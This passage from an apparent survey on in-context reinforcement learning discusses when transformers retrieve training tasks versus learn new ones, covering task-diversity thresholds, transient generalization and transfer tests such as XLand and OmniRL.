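Ortega and colleagues show that an ideal Bayesian predictor's total extra loss, compared with a predictor that knows the true task from the start, is at most log(1/p), where p is the task's prior probability. This bound is 4.6 for a prior of 1 percent and 13.8 for a prior of one in a million. It rises slowly as tasks become rarer, but it is infinite for a task with zero prior probability and so gives no guarantee there.

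How a network represents its tasks also matters. Humplik and colleagues gave their agent a separate component that estimated the task. They compared training it to predict a description of the task, such as the location of the goal, with training it to predict only the task's number on a list of training tasks. Predicting the number helped, but predicting the description worked better. One likely reason is that a description can express a goal between two training goals, whereas a number can only identify a task already on the list.

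Results from their hardest environment suggest that even a good description may not be enough for full generalization. A rolling robot had to discover a hidden sequence of tiles on a 3-by-3 grid, and training covered about 90 percent of the 704 allowed sequences. One agent had clearly learned some structure, because after finding the first two tiles it expected the third to be next to the second, as the rules required. But none of the agents generalized fully to the remaining sequences. Agents that learned to predict an expert's actions, the option closest to imitation, were more prone to overfit the training sequences than agents that learned to predict the description.

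In-context reinforcement learning can therefore be called retrieval when the network's prior is effectively a list of training tasks, and learning when the prior covers tasks that were not in the training data. A network that exactly minimized the loss on a finite set of tasks would have a prior limited to those tasks. Real networks sometimes depart from this ideal, so we can't predict which prior they will acquire from the ideal solution alone.

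### What theory guarantees when imitation is imperfect

Lin and colleagues worked out how far a network trained on limited data can fall short. Their framework separates the algorithm that collects the records from the expert that supplies the actions to imitate. The network's target is the expert's average behaviour given what the network can see, which is the source algorithm itself in algorithm distillation and Thompson sampling in the Decision-Pretrained Transformer. With high probability, the gap in total reward between the trained network and this target is at most

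c · T² · √R · ( √( log(N·T/δ) / n ) + √ε )

T is the number of steps in a run, n is the number of training records, and c is a constant. N measures how many meaningfully different algorithms the network could represent, ε measures how far the best of them is from the target, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. If the network can represent the target exactly, ε is zero, and quadrupling the number of records halves the bound.

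The distribution ratio, R, measures how much the training records differ from those the target would produce itself. In algorithm distillation, R is 1 because the source algorithm produced the records. Otherwise, R can grow exponentially with the length of the run, because small differences in behaviour lead to very different records.

Lin and colleagues found the same tendency in experiments with five-armed slot machines. They trained transformers to predict the best arm from records that mixed random play with Thompson sampling, and the networks performed worse when less of the data came from Thompson sampling. But a network trained on purely random records still followed Thompson sampling closely for about the first 30 of 200 steps, which is better than the theory predicts.

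A small gap does not guarantee good rewards, because the target may be poor. Lin and colleagues point out that no amount of data will make a network outperform a weak source algorithm it imitates. Dong, Guo and colleagues (2025) address this in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning From Suboptimal Historical Data* by giving more weight in the loss to actions that led to better results than the demonstrator's average. This improves the solution for each task but adds no tasks to the prior. They call the network's use of its context "in-context task identification" and draw their test tasks from the training distribution.

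Lin and colleagues' guarantee also holds only on average over the training tasks, so it barely constrains performance on rare ones. In the three-arm example with C at 1 percent, a network that never learned to pull arm 3 would lose up to 0.8 coins per pull in task C, but only 0.008 coins per pull averaged over all tasks. The network could therefore satisfy a strict bound and still fail completely on task C, the only task that separates the two kinds of prior.

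Imitation training doesn't guarantee that a network will match its target on tasks outside the training distribution. Lin and colleagues proved that a transformer with suitable weights can closely approximate good algorithms for slot machine problems over the entire range of inputs. But training only pushes the network to match its target on the kinds of records it sees, and many different sets of weights do that. In their early experiments, the trained networks did poorly when the rewards followed a different distribution or the runs were longer than in training.

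Other researchers have had mixed results with longer runs. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) reports that every model it tested got worse on sequences longer than those in training. The paper calls this a typical sign of amortized inference, in which a network learns a shortcut to the results of Bayesian inference instead of computing them each time. In the example runs that Mikulik and colleagues present, performance held up at 30 steps after training on 20. Lin and colleagues leave open which algorithm a trained transformer actually carries out.

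## How many training tasks are needed before a network learns new ones?

Networks become more likely to solve new tasks as the number of training tasks grows, even though a network that perfectly fit a finite list of tasks would be a retriever. The clearest measurements come from a problem with no actions or rewards. It is simple enough that researchers can calculate what a perfect retriever and a perfect learner would each predict, and check which one a trained network resembles.

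### Two ways to solve a regression problem

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained transformers on linear regression. Each task is a hidden vector w of eight numbers. The network receives up to 16 examples of a task, each pairing an input x, also eight numbers, with an output y. The output is w·x, the sum of the products of matching entries, plus random noise with a variance of 0.25. The network must predict each output from the examples before it.

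Before training, the researchers drew M vectors from a normal distribution and used only those as training tasks. The same M vectors recurred throughout training, but every sequence had new inputs and new noise. For the test, the researchers drew new vectors from the same distribution.

The best possible predictor for the training tasks estimates w as a weighted average of the training vectors:

ŵ = Σᵢ pᵢ wᵢ, with pᵢ ∝ exp( − Σⱼ (yⱼ − wᵢ·xⱼ)² / 2σ² )

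Here wᵢ is the i-th training vector, (xⱼ, yⱼ) are the examples so far, and σ² is the noise variance. The weight pᵢ is large if wᵢ fits the examples well. This predictor is Bayes-optimal when the prior is the list of M training tasks, so it is a perfect retriever.

The best predictor for all vectors from the normal distribution is ridge regression:

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

X is a matrix with one row for each input so far, y lists the outputs, and I is the identity matrix. Ridge regression fits a vector directly to the examples, with a slight pull towards zero that matters less as examples accumulate. It doesn't use the training vectors, so it does no better on old tasks than on new ones.

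A one-dimensional example with invented numbers shows how the retriever differs from ridge regression. Suppose the only training tasks are w = 1 and w = −1, the noise variance is still 0.25, and every input is 1. When the task is w = 1 and the first output is 1, the retriever estimates w at 0.999 and ridge regression at 0.8, so the retriever is faster and more accurate. On a new task with w = 0.5, a first output of 0.5 gives estimates of 0.96 for the retriever and 0.4 for ridge regression. After four outputs of 0.5, the estimates are 1.00 and 0.47, so the additional examples have moved the retriever further from the correct value and ridge regression closer to it.

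### The threshold in regression

Raventós and colleagues trained their main network, an eight-layer transformer, on 128 million sequences in the basic setup. With up to about 64 (2⁶) training vectors, its errors matched the retriever's. It was close to optimal on the training tasks but much worse than ridge regression on new ones. With more vectors, it behaved more like ridge regression and began to outperform the retriever on new tasks by a wide margin.

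A sharper change appeared when the researchers added training data without adding tasks. With 2¹⁴ = 16,384 vectors, the extra data made the network more of a retriever, as one would expect from more practice on the same vectors. With 2¹⁵ = 32,768, it moved the network towards ridge regression instead. The threshold lay between these two numbers whether the researchers enlarged each batch or doubled the number of training steps.

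At the threshold, the network did about as well as ridge regression on new tasks, while a perfect retriever did much worse. This is evidence against the explanation that a long enough list makes retrieval work on new tasks because some training vector is always close to the new one. Raventós and colleagues tested whether the network might instead have stored its vectors imprecisely, blurring the list into a broader prior. They simulated this by replacing each training vector with a cloud of nearby vectors, and chose the cloud size that best suited the new tasks. The network still did better than this blurred retriever.

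They also tested the network on vectors halfway between two training vectors, rescaled to a similar length. After training on 32 vectors, the network did no better on these than the retriever. After 1,024 it did better than the retriever but worse than ridge regression, and after 32,768 it matched ridge regression.

### Why learning new tasks costs training loss

The weighted average has the lowest possible loss on the training tasks, so any other prediction, including ridge regression's, has a higher loss on them. In the one-dimensional example, ridge regression predicts 0.8 after the first example of w = 1, while the retriever already predicts 0.999. With few examples, a network can't distinguish old vectors from new ones, so any allowance it makes for new vectors reduces its accuracy on old ones.

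A predictor could in principle allow for new tasks with very little extra loss on the training tasks. If it kept 99 percent of its prior on the list and spread 1 percent over all other vectors, its total extra log-loss on a training sequence would be at most about 0.01. The predictions of the networks in the experiment instead came to resemble ridge regression even on the training tasks, with a clear gap between their loss and the retriever's.

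Raventós and colleagues tested whether longer training would change the result, using a smaller, four-layer network whose threshold lay between 2¹¹ (2,048) and 2¹² (4,096) vectors. Below the threshold, the network approached ridge regression early in training but later moved back towards the retriever. Above the threshold, it kept approaching ridge regression even when they trained it for two million steps, four times as long as before.

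### Three phases in image classification

Kirsch and colleagues found a similar change with images. They created tasks from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, by applying a random linear transformation to the pixels and shuffling the labels. Each sequence contained up to 100 transformed images. As the researchers increased the number of tasks, its behaviour went through three phases:

- With few tasks, it memorized them and classified the first image of a sequence as well as the last. Presumably a single transformed image was enough to reveal the task.
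- With more tasks, its accuracy rose over the course of a sequence, but only on training tasks. This is task retrieval.
- With at least 2¹³ = 8,192 tasks, its accuracy also rose on new transformations, and even on pictures of clothing from a different collection.

The last change was abrupt. To study it, Kirsch and colleagues trained a small transformer with several different numbers of tasks, using 32 random seeds for each. Almost every run ended in one of two clusters, retrievers or general learners. At around 6,000 tasks, runs that differed only in their seed could end in either cluster, and with more tasks all of them became general learners. A single training run near the threshold is therefore weak evidence of where the threshold is.

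The general learners in this experiment had a lower training loss than the retrievers, the opposite of what the regression results would suggest. The two findings are compatible, because a perfect retriever would still have had the lowest loss. A small network can't store thousands of transformations well enough to be a perfect retriever, so once there are enough tasks, a general procedure gives it a lower loss even on the tasks it was trained on.

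More tasks also made training harder. With 65,536 tasks, the loss hardly moved for about 35,000 steps and then dropped sharply. This plateau grew longer as tasks were added, though larger batches shortened it. When training was limited to 50,000 steps, networks generalized only if they had enough tasks but not too many. Kirsch and colleagues removed the plateau by using one fixed arrangement of labels in part of each batch, which gave the network something easy to memorize first.

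### A test in reinforcement learning

Wang and colleagues, who had dismissed much earlier work as task recognition, ran the closest equivalent experiment for in-context reinforcement learning. They built AnyMDP, a generator that produces small environments with random dynamics and rewards. In this experiment, each environment had 16 states and five actions. The generator makes the most valuable states hard to reach by chance, so an agent has to explore deliberately.

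The researchers used the training method behind their network OmniRL. They recorded agents ranging from optimal players to ordinary learning algorithms, and labelled every step with the optimal action. The network learned to predict these labels from the record so far, much like the Decision-Pretrained Transformer. The researchers made four training sets of 128,000 sequences each, drawn from 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 128,000 different tasks respectively.

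They measured the gain from context after t steps as

dₜ = 1 − Lₜ / L₀

Lₜ is the average loss in predicting the optimal action after t steps of context, and L₀ is the loss with no context. If the network starts by giving each of the five actions equal probability, L₀ is 1.61. A gain of 80 percent then leaves a loss of 0.32, so the network typically gives the optimal action a probability of about 72 percent.

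| Training tasks | Sequences per task | Best gain on training tasks | Best gain on unseen tasks | Steps to 80% gain, training tasks | Steps to 80% gain, unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,280 | over 81.0% | 17.9% | 880 | never reached |
| 1,000 | 128 | over 65.4% | 38.0% | not reached | never reached |
| 10,000 | about 13 | at least 86.6% | 84.4% | 2,400 | 3,900 |
| 128,000 | 1 | at least 84.5% | at least 84.8% | 5,200 | 5,100 |

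Wang and colleagues stopped some runs early, when performance on unseen tasks began to fall, so several of the results on training tasks are only lower limits on what the networks could have reached with more training. This probably explains why the run with 1,000 tasks looks worse on its training tasks than the run with 100.

The values in the unseen column jump somewhere between 1,000 and 10,000 training tasks. With 100 tasks, the network did well on the tasks it had trained on but gained little from context on unseen tasks, as expected if it were retrieving tasks it already knew. With 10,000, it gained nearly the same amount from context on training and unseen tasks.

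The gain measures how well the network predicts optimal actions, not how much reward it earns. Reward also depends on where the errors occur, since a small error in a critical state can ruin an episode, while many errors in unimportant states may not reduce the reward at all. The contexts also came from recorded agents, so this test doesn't show whether the network would have found the same information by exploring on its own.

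All four training sets had the same number of sequences, so ten times as many tasks meant a tenth as many sequences for each. In the regression experiment, more sequences per task pushed networks towards retrieval when the number of tasks was below the threshold. Some of the improvement from 1,000 to 10,000 tasks may therefore come from less repetition of each task rather than greater variety.

### How learning fades with overtraining

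The networks did not always keep their ability to handle unseen tasks. That ability peaked after 2,000 training iterations in the run with 100 tasks, after 14,000 in the run with 1,000, and after 72,000 in the run with 10,000. After the peak, predictions on unseen tasks got worse while predictions on training tasks kept improving. Only the run with 128,000 tasks was still at its best on unseen tasks when training ended after 80,000 iterations.

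Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, studied the same effect in eight-dimensional regression with two-layer transformers. When they trained on 16 to 128 vectors, the error on new vectors first fell towards that of ridge regression, the general solution, and then rose to that of the retriever. With 362 vectors or more, the networks reached ridge regression and stayed there.

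It is easy to see why a network would end up as a retriever, since retrieval has the lower training loss. It is less obvious why it would approach the general solution first. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain this as a trade-off between loss and complexity. A retriever has to store every training task, so it becomes more complex with each one, while ridge regression is the same formula for any number of tasks. They model the odds between the two solutions as

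log(odds of retrieval) = γ · N^(1−α) · ΔL − log 2 · (K_R^β − K_L^β)

N is the number of training steps, and ΔL is the retriever's advantage in average loss on the training tasks. K_R and K_L are the complexities of the retriever and the learner, which the researchers estimate by compressing the code and data each would need. They fit the constants α, β and γ to the behaviour of real transformers.

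Early in training, N is small and the complexity term dominates, which favours the learner. Later, the retriever's advantage in loss adds up and can outweigh its complexity. More training tasks delay the switch from learner to retriever by making the retriever more complex and shrinking its advantage in loss.

With only three fitted constants, this formula very closely predicted transformers' outputs in regression and two other problems, including for combinations of number of tasks and training length that the researchers had left out of the fit. But the estimate of complexity is crude. In three conditions of a classification problem, the researchers had to multiply the measured size of the learner's code by five to get a good match.

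Carroll and colleagues reached a similar explanation with a different measure of complexity, roughly the number of parameters a trained network effectively uses. For retrievers, this measure rose with the number of tasks and passed the value for ridge regression at about the number where fading began. But it levelled off above 32 vectors, which surprised them and may mean the networks were only approximate retrievers.

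Researchers disagree about whether learning also fades above the threshold. Raventós and colleagues saw no sign of this in two million training steps. But Wurgaft and colleagues studied a simpler problem, predicting the colours of balls drawn from an urn, and found that even networks trained on many tasks slowly shifted towards retrieval. Under their formula, the switch could take practically forever if the retriever and the learner make nearly the same predictions.

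*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) may reconcile the two views. The researchers trained two-layer transformers on Markov chains, sequences in which each symbol depends only on the one before, and found evidence of two thresholds in the number of training tasks. Below the lower threshold, the network learns to retrieve training tasks and never finds the best general solution. Between the two, it finds that solution but later loses it. Above the upper threshold, it seems to keep the solution for good.

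They attribute the lower threshold to which of two circuits forms first, and the upper threshold to limited storage, since beyond it the network can't reliably store and retrieve any of the chains. They infer permanence by extrapolation. As the number of chains K approached a value K₂, the time before the network reverted to retrieval grew roughly as 1/(K₂ − K)², which would become infinite at K₂.

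The number of training tasks a network needs therefore depends partly on how long it trains. The training loss doesn't show when a network is losing its ability to learn new tasks. In the simplified network of *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), the training loss falls steadily for any number of training tasks, but the loss on new tasks rises when there are few training tasks and falls when there are many. Researchers have to test on unseen tasks during training to notice the difference.

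Most of these studies compare a network's predictions with those of the two ideal solutions, but different beliefs about a task can lead to the same prediction. Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, tried to measure the beliefs directly. They let a network continue a sequence on its own, found the task that best explained the result, and repeated this many times to obtain a distribution over tasks. The threshold and the fading both appeared in these distributions, for regression, urns and Markov chains. In regression with few training tasks, however, the distribution for an unfamiliar sequence matched neither the retriever nor the learner. Aswadi and colleagues can't tell whether the network or their method caused the mismatch.

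### Broader learners adapt more slowly

Wang and colleagues also found that training on more tasks made adaptation longer, which they call a tax on generalization. The network trained on 100 tasks needed 880 steps of context to reach an 80 percent gain on its training tasks, while the network trained on 128,000 needed 5,200.

We would expect this kind of difference because the networks need different amounts of information. Seven well-chosen yes-or-no questions are enough to identify one of 100 tasks. A network without a usable list of tasks has to estimate what each of five actions does in each of 16 states. That makes 80 combinations, and 5,200 steps allow an average of 65 tries at each. Gibson and colleagues likewise note that identifying a known Markov chain takes a shorter sequence than estimating an unknown one.

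The network trained on 10,000 tasks reached the 80 percent mark after 2,400 steps on training tasks and 3,900 on unseen ones, so it probably still stored some knowledge of its training tasks. It was also faster on unseen tasks than the network trained on 128,000, which needed 5,100 steps and finished with almost the same gain. For new environments from this generator, the main benefit of training on 128,000 tasks instead of 10,000 was apparently that the ability to learn new tasks did not fade during the training run.

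This trade-off affects how we should read published comparisons. If a test is short and its tasks resemble those in training, a retriever can beat a more general learner. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend judging networks by their performance at the end of a long context. This is a sensible way to measure generality, but a user who knows the possible tasks in advance may reasonably prefer the faster retriever.

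Training on more tasks does not always reduce accuracy on the training tasks. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) compares two kinds of theoretical learner. For a kernel learner, which uses fixed features of the data, more training tasks improved performance on unseen tasks but reduced it on training tasks. When the learner could adapt its features, more training tasks mainly improved performance on unseen tasks.

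How often unusual tasks appear also matters. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (Azizian and Hasan, 2026) analyses heavy-tailed training distributions, in which extreme tasks are rare but not negligible. These distributions help a network identify the right task when test tasks differ from those in training. But they make it harder to generalize from limited training data, because a small sample represents the extremes poorly.

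Too much diversity can cause a different problem if the weights keep changing after the first round of training. Seth, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning*, trained ordinary reinforcement learning agents on one set of tasks after another. Diverse training reduced the drop in performance when a new set began, but over a sequence of ten sets, agents with very diverse tasks levelled off at lower success rates on the new ones. These agents learned through weight updates, so the result doesn't bear directly on in-context learning.

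### Why no threshold is universal

The experiments place the transition at very different numbers of tasks:

| Experiment | What a task is | Tasks at the transition |
|---|---|---|
| Raventós and colleagues, eight layers | A vector of eight numbers | 16,384 to 32,768 |
| Raventós and colleagues, four layers | A vector of eight numbers | 2,048 to 4,096 |
| Carroll and colleagues, two layers | A vector of eight numbers | 128 to 362 |
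| Kirsch and colleagues | A transformation of digit images | About 6,000 to 8,192 |
| Wang and colleagues | A random environment with 16 states | 1,000 to 10,000 |

The first three rows differ by a factor of more than 100 although the problem is almost the same, partly because the definitions differ. Raventós and colleagues looked for the point where the effect of additional data changes, while Carroll and colleagues looked at which solution the network resembled at the end of training.

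Model size also matters, but not in a simple way. Adding layers or widening the internal representation raised the threshold of the four-layer network, while widening the eight-layer network had no effect. Wurgaft and colleagues also found more retrieval in networks with wider internal layers. A larger network can store more tasks, so it can keep relying on retrieval for longer. But Kirsch and colleagues found that networks could be too small to learn a general procedure at all. In their experiments, the amount of information a network could carry through a sequence was a better predictor of its ability to learn than its number of parameters.

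Parameter counts don't explain the regression results either. Carroll and colleagues' two-layer network had 2.65 million parameters, while Raventós and colleagues' eight-layer network had only about 1.6 million, by a rough calculation. The difference in depth may matter, and Carroll and colleagues also used half as much noise.

Raventós and colleagues varied the strength of weight decay, a form of regularization that penalizes large weights, by a factor of 1,000. Stronger weight decay consistently reduced the number of training tasks the network needed before it could learn new ones, but it also made the predictions worse.

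The threshold doubled each time the dimension of the task did, from roughly 2¹⁴ vectors in eight dimensions to 2¹⁵ in 16 and 2¹⁶ in 32. The number of vectors needed to cover the whole space grows much faster, exponentially with dimension. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025), a theoretical analysis, also finds a transition that depends on the ratio of tasks to dimensions, but places it at a ratio of one. In eight dimensions that would mean eight tasks, whereas the transformers of Raventós and colleagues were still retrieving at 64. The threshold may be proportional to dimension in other settings too, but the ratio clearly varies between settings.

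The variety of the training tasks matters as well as their number. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) describes networks trained on regression vectors from a cap around one pole of a sphere and tested on vectors near the opposite pole. They succeeded once the cap extended about 120 degrees from its pole, whatever the dimension. In three dimensions such a cap covers three quarters of the sphere, and in higher dimensions it covers more. A network trained on many tasks from a small region may therefore still learn to solve only similar tasks.

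A network can need few training tasks when the general solution is simple. In grid worlds, 80 training goals were enough for Lee and colleagues' network to learn new ones, perhaps because a rule for returning to the reward is less complex than a list of 80 goals.

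## What happens on tasks unlike those in training?

Most of the new tasks in the diversity experiments came from the same generator as the training tasks. Tests on tasks less like those in training are rarer, and *Vintix* notes that most meta-reinforcement learning experiments stay within a single domain. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* repeats the hypothesis that trained networks run a reinforcement learning algorithm internally. If they do, they should handle tasks that look nothing like their training, as long as they can read the observations and rewards, which makes tests on such tasks more informative.

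We can order the tests by how much changes between training and testing:

| Kind of test | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| New goal | Which outcome earns the reward | The effects of actions, and the inputs and outputs |
| Changed dynamics | What actions or objects do, and often the reward | The setting, and the inputs and outputs |
| New environment | The whole task | The format of inputs and outputs |
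| New observations and actions | The task and the meaning of every input and output | Only the aim of earning reward |

Networks usually succeed with new goals, but results are mixed when the dynamics change, and the known gains are small when the observations and actions are new. OmniRL transferred well to new environments after its designers converted them into a familiar format. The shared format can also be text, as it is for the language model trained on games in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*.

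However, how much a task differs from those in training does not alone predict whether a network will succeed. Two well-known methods did badly on new rules in a simple grid world, which is a smaller change than the ones OmniRL handled. A network that is able to learn can also fail because its context is too short or its input lacks information it needs.

### New goals and changed dynamics

Recent papers still test generalization with new goals. In their work on suboptimal data, Dong and colleagues split the Dark Room goals into 80 for training and 20 for testing, as Lee and colleagues had done. If the 20 test squares are chosen at random, almost all of them will be next to a training goal.

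A network trained on very few goals can fail when only the goal changes. Kirsch (2025), in *Automating AI Research*, trained transformers on learning histories from the Ant, a simulated four-legged robot that had to walk either forwards or backwards. A network trained on one direction did not improve when rewarded for the other. A network trained on both could improve in either direction, but in some runs it kept walking the wrong way. Kirsch suspects that it settled on a direction early and then ignored its rewards. The network seems to have been retrieving one of the two tasks it was trained on.

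In *AMAGO*, Grigsby, Fan and Zhu (2023) trained a transformer on reward instead of imitation. One of their tests was Meta-World ML-1, in which a robot arm must infer a hidden goal within a single kind of task. Context length made almost no difference to success on training goals, but success on new goals fell slightly as the context grew. Grigsby and colleagues suggest that long contexts encourage overfitting when the training tasks are so similar. The rewards in ML-1 also reveal the goal quickly, so a longer context adds little. ML-1 can't show whether an arm that has learned to open drawers could learn to press buttons.

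Grigsby and colleagues also tested changed dynamics, using an agent that had to reach up to three given locations in an unfamiliar maze. In one version, the effects of its actions changed at random every episode, and it did nearly as well as when they were fixed. Like Sinii and colleagues' network with random action codes, it had been trained to work out what its actions do, so training had included this kind of change even if the particular effects were new.

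*RL³* (2023) describes a subtler test, on the ten-state random environments of Duan and colleagues. A parameter α controls how evenly an action spreads its probability over the next states. The effective number of next states is roughly

(10α + 1) / (α + 1)

This gives 5.5 for training, where α is 1, and 2.8 for the test, where α is 0.25. The test environments are therefore more predictable than most training environments. But any of them could still have appeared in training, so a network could succeed on them without going beyond its prior.

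In all of these tests, the task stays fixed while the agent gathers experience. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* argues that good scores on held-out tasks don't show whether an agent can discard old experience when the task changes midway.

### Why two methods failed in XLand

The clearest failures come from a much larger set of tasks. *XLand-100B* (Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues, 2024) contains learning histories for 28,876 tasks in a grid world, about 113 billion steps in all. Each task has a hidden goal and up to nine hidden rules. For example, a rule might replace two adjacent objects with a new one. The agent sees only a 5-by-5 area around itself.

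The objects move to new random positions at the start of every episode. Returning to wherever the reward was could explain the Dark Room results, but that rule doesn't help here. The agent has to learn what to do with the objects.

Nikulin and colleagues trained algorithm distillation on this dataset and on a simpler one with 10,000 tasks and no rules, then tested it on 1,024 unseen tasks for 500 episodes each. With the simpler dataset, its average return rose from about 0.28 to 0.4, and with the larger one it reached a similar level faster. This improvement can't have come from returning to a fixed place, but the network remained far below the agents it imitated, which had finished with average returns of about 0.9.

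Unfamiliar tasks were not the main problem. When Nikulin and colleagues tested the network on its own training tasks, it improved on those with few rules but struggled on those with many. They believe it had not yet learned to solve the training tasks, and two features of the experiment may explain why:

- **Short contexts.** Each history in the larger dataset is 121,856 steps long, but the longest context was 4,096 steps, about 3 percent of that. The recorded agent may hardly improve over such a short stretch, which leaves the network little improvement to imitate. Many histories also start at a high reward, because the agents had already trained on other tasks.
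- **Too little training.** Results improved as the number of training tasks rose from 100 to 3,000, but Nikulin and colleagues judged that a single pass through the full dataset was clearly not enough.

The experiment therefore shows that algorithm distillation is hard to scale up to complex tasks, but not that it cannot learn them. Slow adaptation may also handicap it. In Grigsby and colleagues' comparison on Dark Key-to-Door, algorithm distillation took several thousand steps longer than their reward-trained agent to reach its final performance. They attribute this to the training data, which determine how fast an imitator adapts.

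The Decision-Pretrained Transformer did worse, showing no improvement even on the simplest XLand tasks. Nikulin and colleagues traced the likely cause by training it on Dark Key-to-Door with and without an extra input that showed whether the agent already had the key. The model found both the key and the door with this input, but without it the reward levelled off at 1, which means the model found only the key.

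The network failed because its record covered only earlier episodes, so on a given square it lacked the information to choose between looking for the key and looking for the door. Lee and colleagues' practical version differs from their theorem in this respect. The same difference would hurt performance even more in XLand, where the agent also has to remember objects it can no longer see.

### OmniRL in environments it had never seen

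Wang and colleagues, who ran the task-count experiment with AnyMDP, trained the full version of OmniRL on 512,000 random tasks from that generator. Each task had between 16 and 128 states and five actions. The network received each state as a number that did not indicate which states were its neighbours.

They then tested it on several standard problems that were absent from its training. In CliffWalking, the agent crosses a grid beside a cliff. In FrozenLake, it crosses a grid with holes, and on slippery ice it moves in the intended direction only a third of the time. In Pendulum, it has to swing a pendulum upright and hold it there. The scores are on a scale from random play to the best possible policy:

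score = (R − R_random) / (R_best − R_random)

On slippery FrozenLake, for example, OmniRL reached the goal in 60 percent of episodes, compared with 1.3 percent for random play and 75 percent for the best policy. This gives a score of about 80 percent.

Wang and colleagues compared OmniRL with two ordinary algorithms that learn each task from scratch. Q-learning keeps a table of the estimated value of each action in each state, and PPO (proximal policy optimization) adjusts the weights of a neural network. The researchers tuned both algorithms for each task or family of tasks. They also trained a second OmniRL on tasks from Garnet, an older generator.

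The table gives each learner's best score within 10,000 episodes. The number in brackets is how many steps the learner needed to come within about 1 percent of that score.

| Test task | Q-learning | PPO | OmniRL trained on AnyMDP | OmniRL trained on Garnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New AnyMDP tasks, 64 states | 83.7% (1.1 million) | 58.3% (1.1 million) | 91.3% (7,700) | 47.1% (6,600) |
| New Garnet tasks, 64 states | 98.7% (614,000) | 98.1% (96,000) | 80.4% (8,000) | 87.3% (7,400) |
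| Slot machines, five arms | 92.1% (100) | 95.6% (1,200) | 82.5% (103) | 46.6% (33) |
| CliffWalking | 100% (3,100) | 95.9% (99,300) | 100% (3,000) | 63% (29,000) |
| FrozenLake, not slippery | 95.3% (23,600) | 96.8% (18,200) | 99.8% (300) | 75.1% (4,000) |
| FrozenLake, slippery | 96% (208,000) | 95.6% (73,600) | 79.5% (7,700) | 31.3% (11,800) |
| Pendulum, normal gravity | 90.2% (2 million) | 98.3% (186,000) | 73.4% (33,000) | 0% |
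| Dark Room, 10 by 10 | 89% (31,100) | 92.3% (15,700) | 91.7% (2,800) | 75.6% (20,800) |

OmniRL, the network trained on AnyMDP, clearly transferred to unfamiliar tasks. Its main advantage there was speed, as it usually levelled off after far fewer steps than the ordinary algorithms. Its final scores were less impressive. Wang and colleagues compared all three methods on 12 tasks or groups of tasks from outside AnyMDP, including other versions of Pendulum, Dark Room and Garnet. OmniRL scored highest only on FrozenLake without slipping and tied for the highest score on CliffWalking.

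By contrast, it beat both algorithms at every size on new AnyMDP tasks with 16 to 128 states. Part of that lead might disappear with more episodes, because PPO was still improving close to the limit of 10,000.

The step counts can also mislead, because a learner that stops improving early gets a low number. The network trained on Garnet needed only 33 steps on the slot machines, but it levelled off at less than half the possible score.

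A stored list of solutions can't explain these results, because the generator would almost never produce CliffWalking or FrozenLake. The rule of returning to a rewarded place can't explain them either, at least on slippery ice, where repeating a successful series of moves usually leads somewhere else.

Another experiment supports this. Wang and colleagues gave OmniRL a record of random play on slippery FrozenLake, in which only about 1.5 percent of episodes succeeded. The network then reached the goal in 54 percent of its first 20 episodes and 67 percent of episodes 180 to 200. A network that only matched the skill in its context would have stayed close to 1.5 percent. Conservative Q-learning, an algorithm designed to learn from existing records, succeeded in 38 percent of its first 20 episodes but later overtook OmniRL, reaching 72 percent.

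On the Bayesian account, OmniRL seems to have a prior broad enough to include many tasks it was not trained on. The number of training tasks only partly explains this. Wang and colleagues trained algorithm distillation, noise distillation and the Decision-Pretrained Transformer on a smaller AnyMDP dataset, and all three did much worse than OmniRL on new tasks from the same generator. They attribute the difference to OmniRL's training data, which labels the optimal action at every step and marks the kind of agent that chose each action.

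### How much help OmniRL needed

The researchers had to convert the test tasks into OmniRL's format. They divided Pendulum's continuous positions and speeds into 60 numbered cells. When a task had fewer than five actions, they assigned the spare outputs to existing actions. FrozenLake has four moves, so two of the network's five outputs produced the same move. This helped slightly, but the network still had to learn what each output did.

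Changing the rewards is more significant. In FrozenLake the agent received 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for falling into a hole, and on ice without slipping it also lost 0.05 for every other step. For Pendulum, the researchers used

r′ = max( r/30 + 0.1, −0.1 )

This makes the reward slightly positive when the pendulum is nearly upright and gives all very bad positions the same reward. Wang and colleagues found that suitable reward shaping was important for OmniRL to work.

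Multiplying every reward by ten would not affect an ideal learner, because the best policy stays the same. OmniRL's dependence on shaping suggests that it learned to use rewards of roughly the size it saw in training. In Switch, a two-agent game, the shaping also revealed part of the solution, because an agent received 0.08 for moving closer to its goal and lost 0.12 for moving away. OmniRL's success there is therefore weaker evidence that it can explore.

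*ICR-RL* (2025) criticizes OmniRL for being limited to discrete environments and requiring massive training on reinforcement learning data. Wang and colleagues themselves list continuous states and actions as an unsolved problem.

Some shortfalls have causes other than the format. OmniRL scored 90.5 and 91.8 percent on Pendulum with weaker gravity, so it could handle the numbered cells. At normal gravity, the motor is too weak to lift the pendulum directly, and the agent has to swing it back and forth to build momentum. OmniRL's score fell to 73.4 percent, while Q-learning, which also needs discrete states, reached 90.2 percent after two million steps. A short context is an unlikely cause, because Wang and colleagues had extended OmniRL's training to sequences of 512,000 steps and its performance levelled off after 33,000. OmniRL may be worse at learning long manoeuvres whose rewards come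 late.

### Why the choice of generator mattered

Garnet and AnyMDP both generate random tasks, but only training on AnyMDP led to broad transfer. Garnet tasks have no terminal states (states that end an episode, such as a goal or a hole). A random agent also visits their states fairly evenly, so finding the good ones takes little searching.

AnyMDP's most valuable states are hard to reach, and Wang and colleagues proved how hard. With the states ranked from low to high value, the share of time a random agent spends in the state at rank j is limited by

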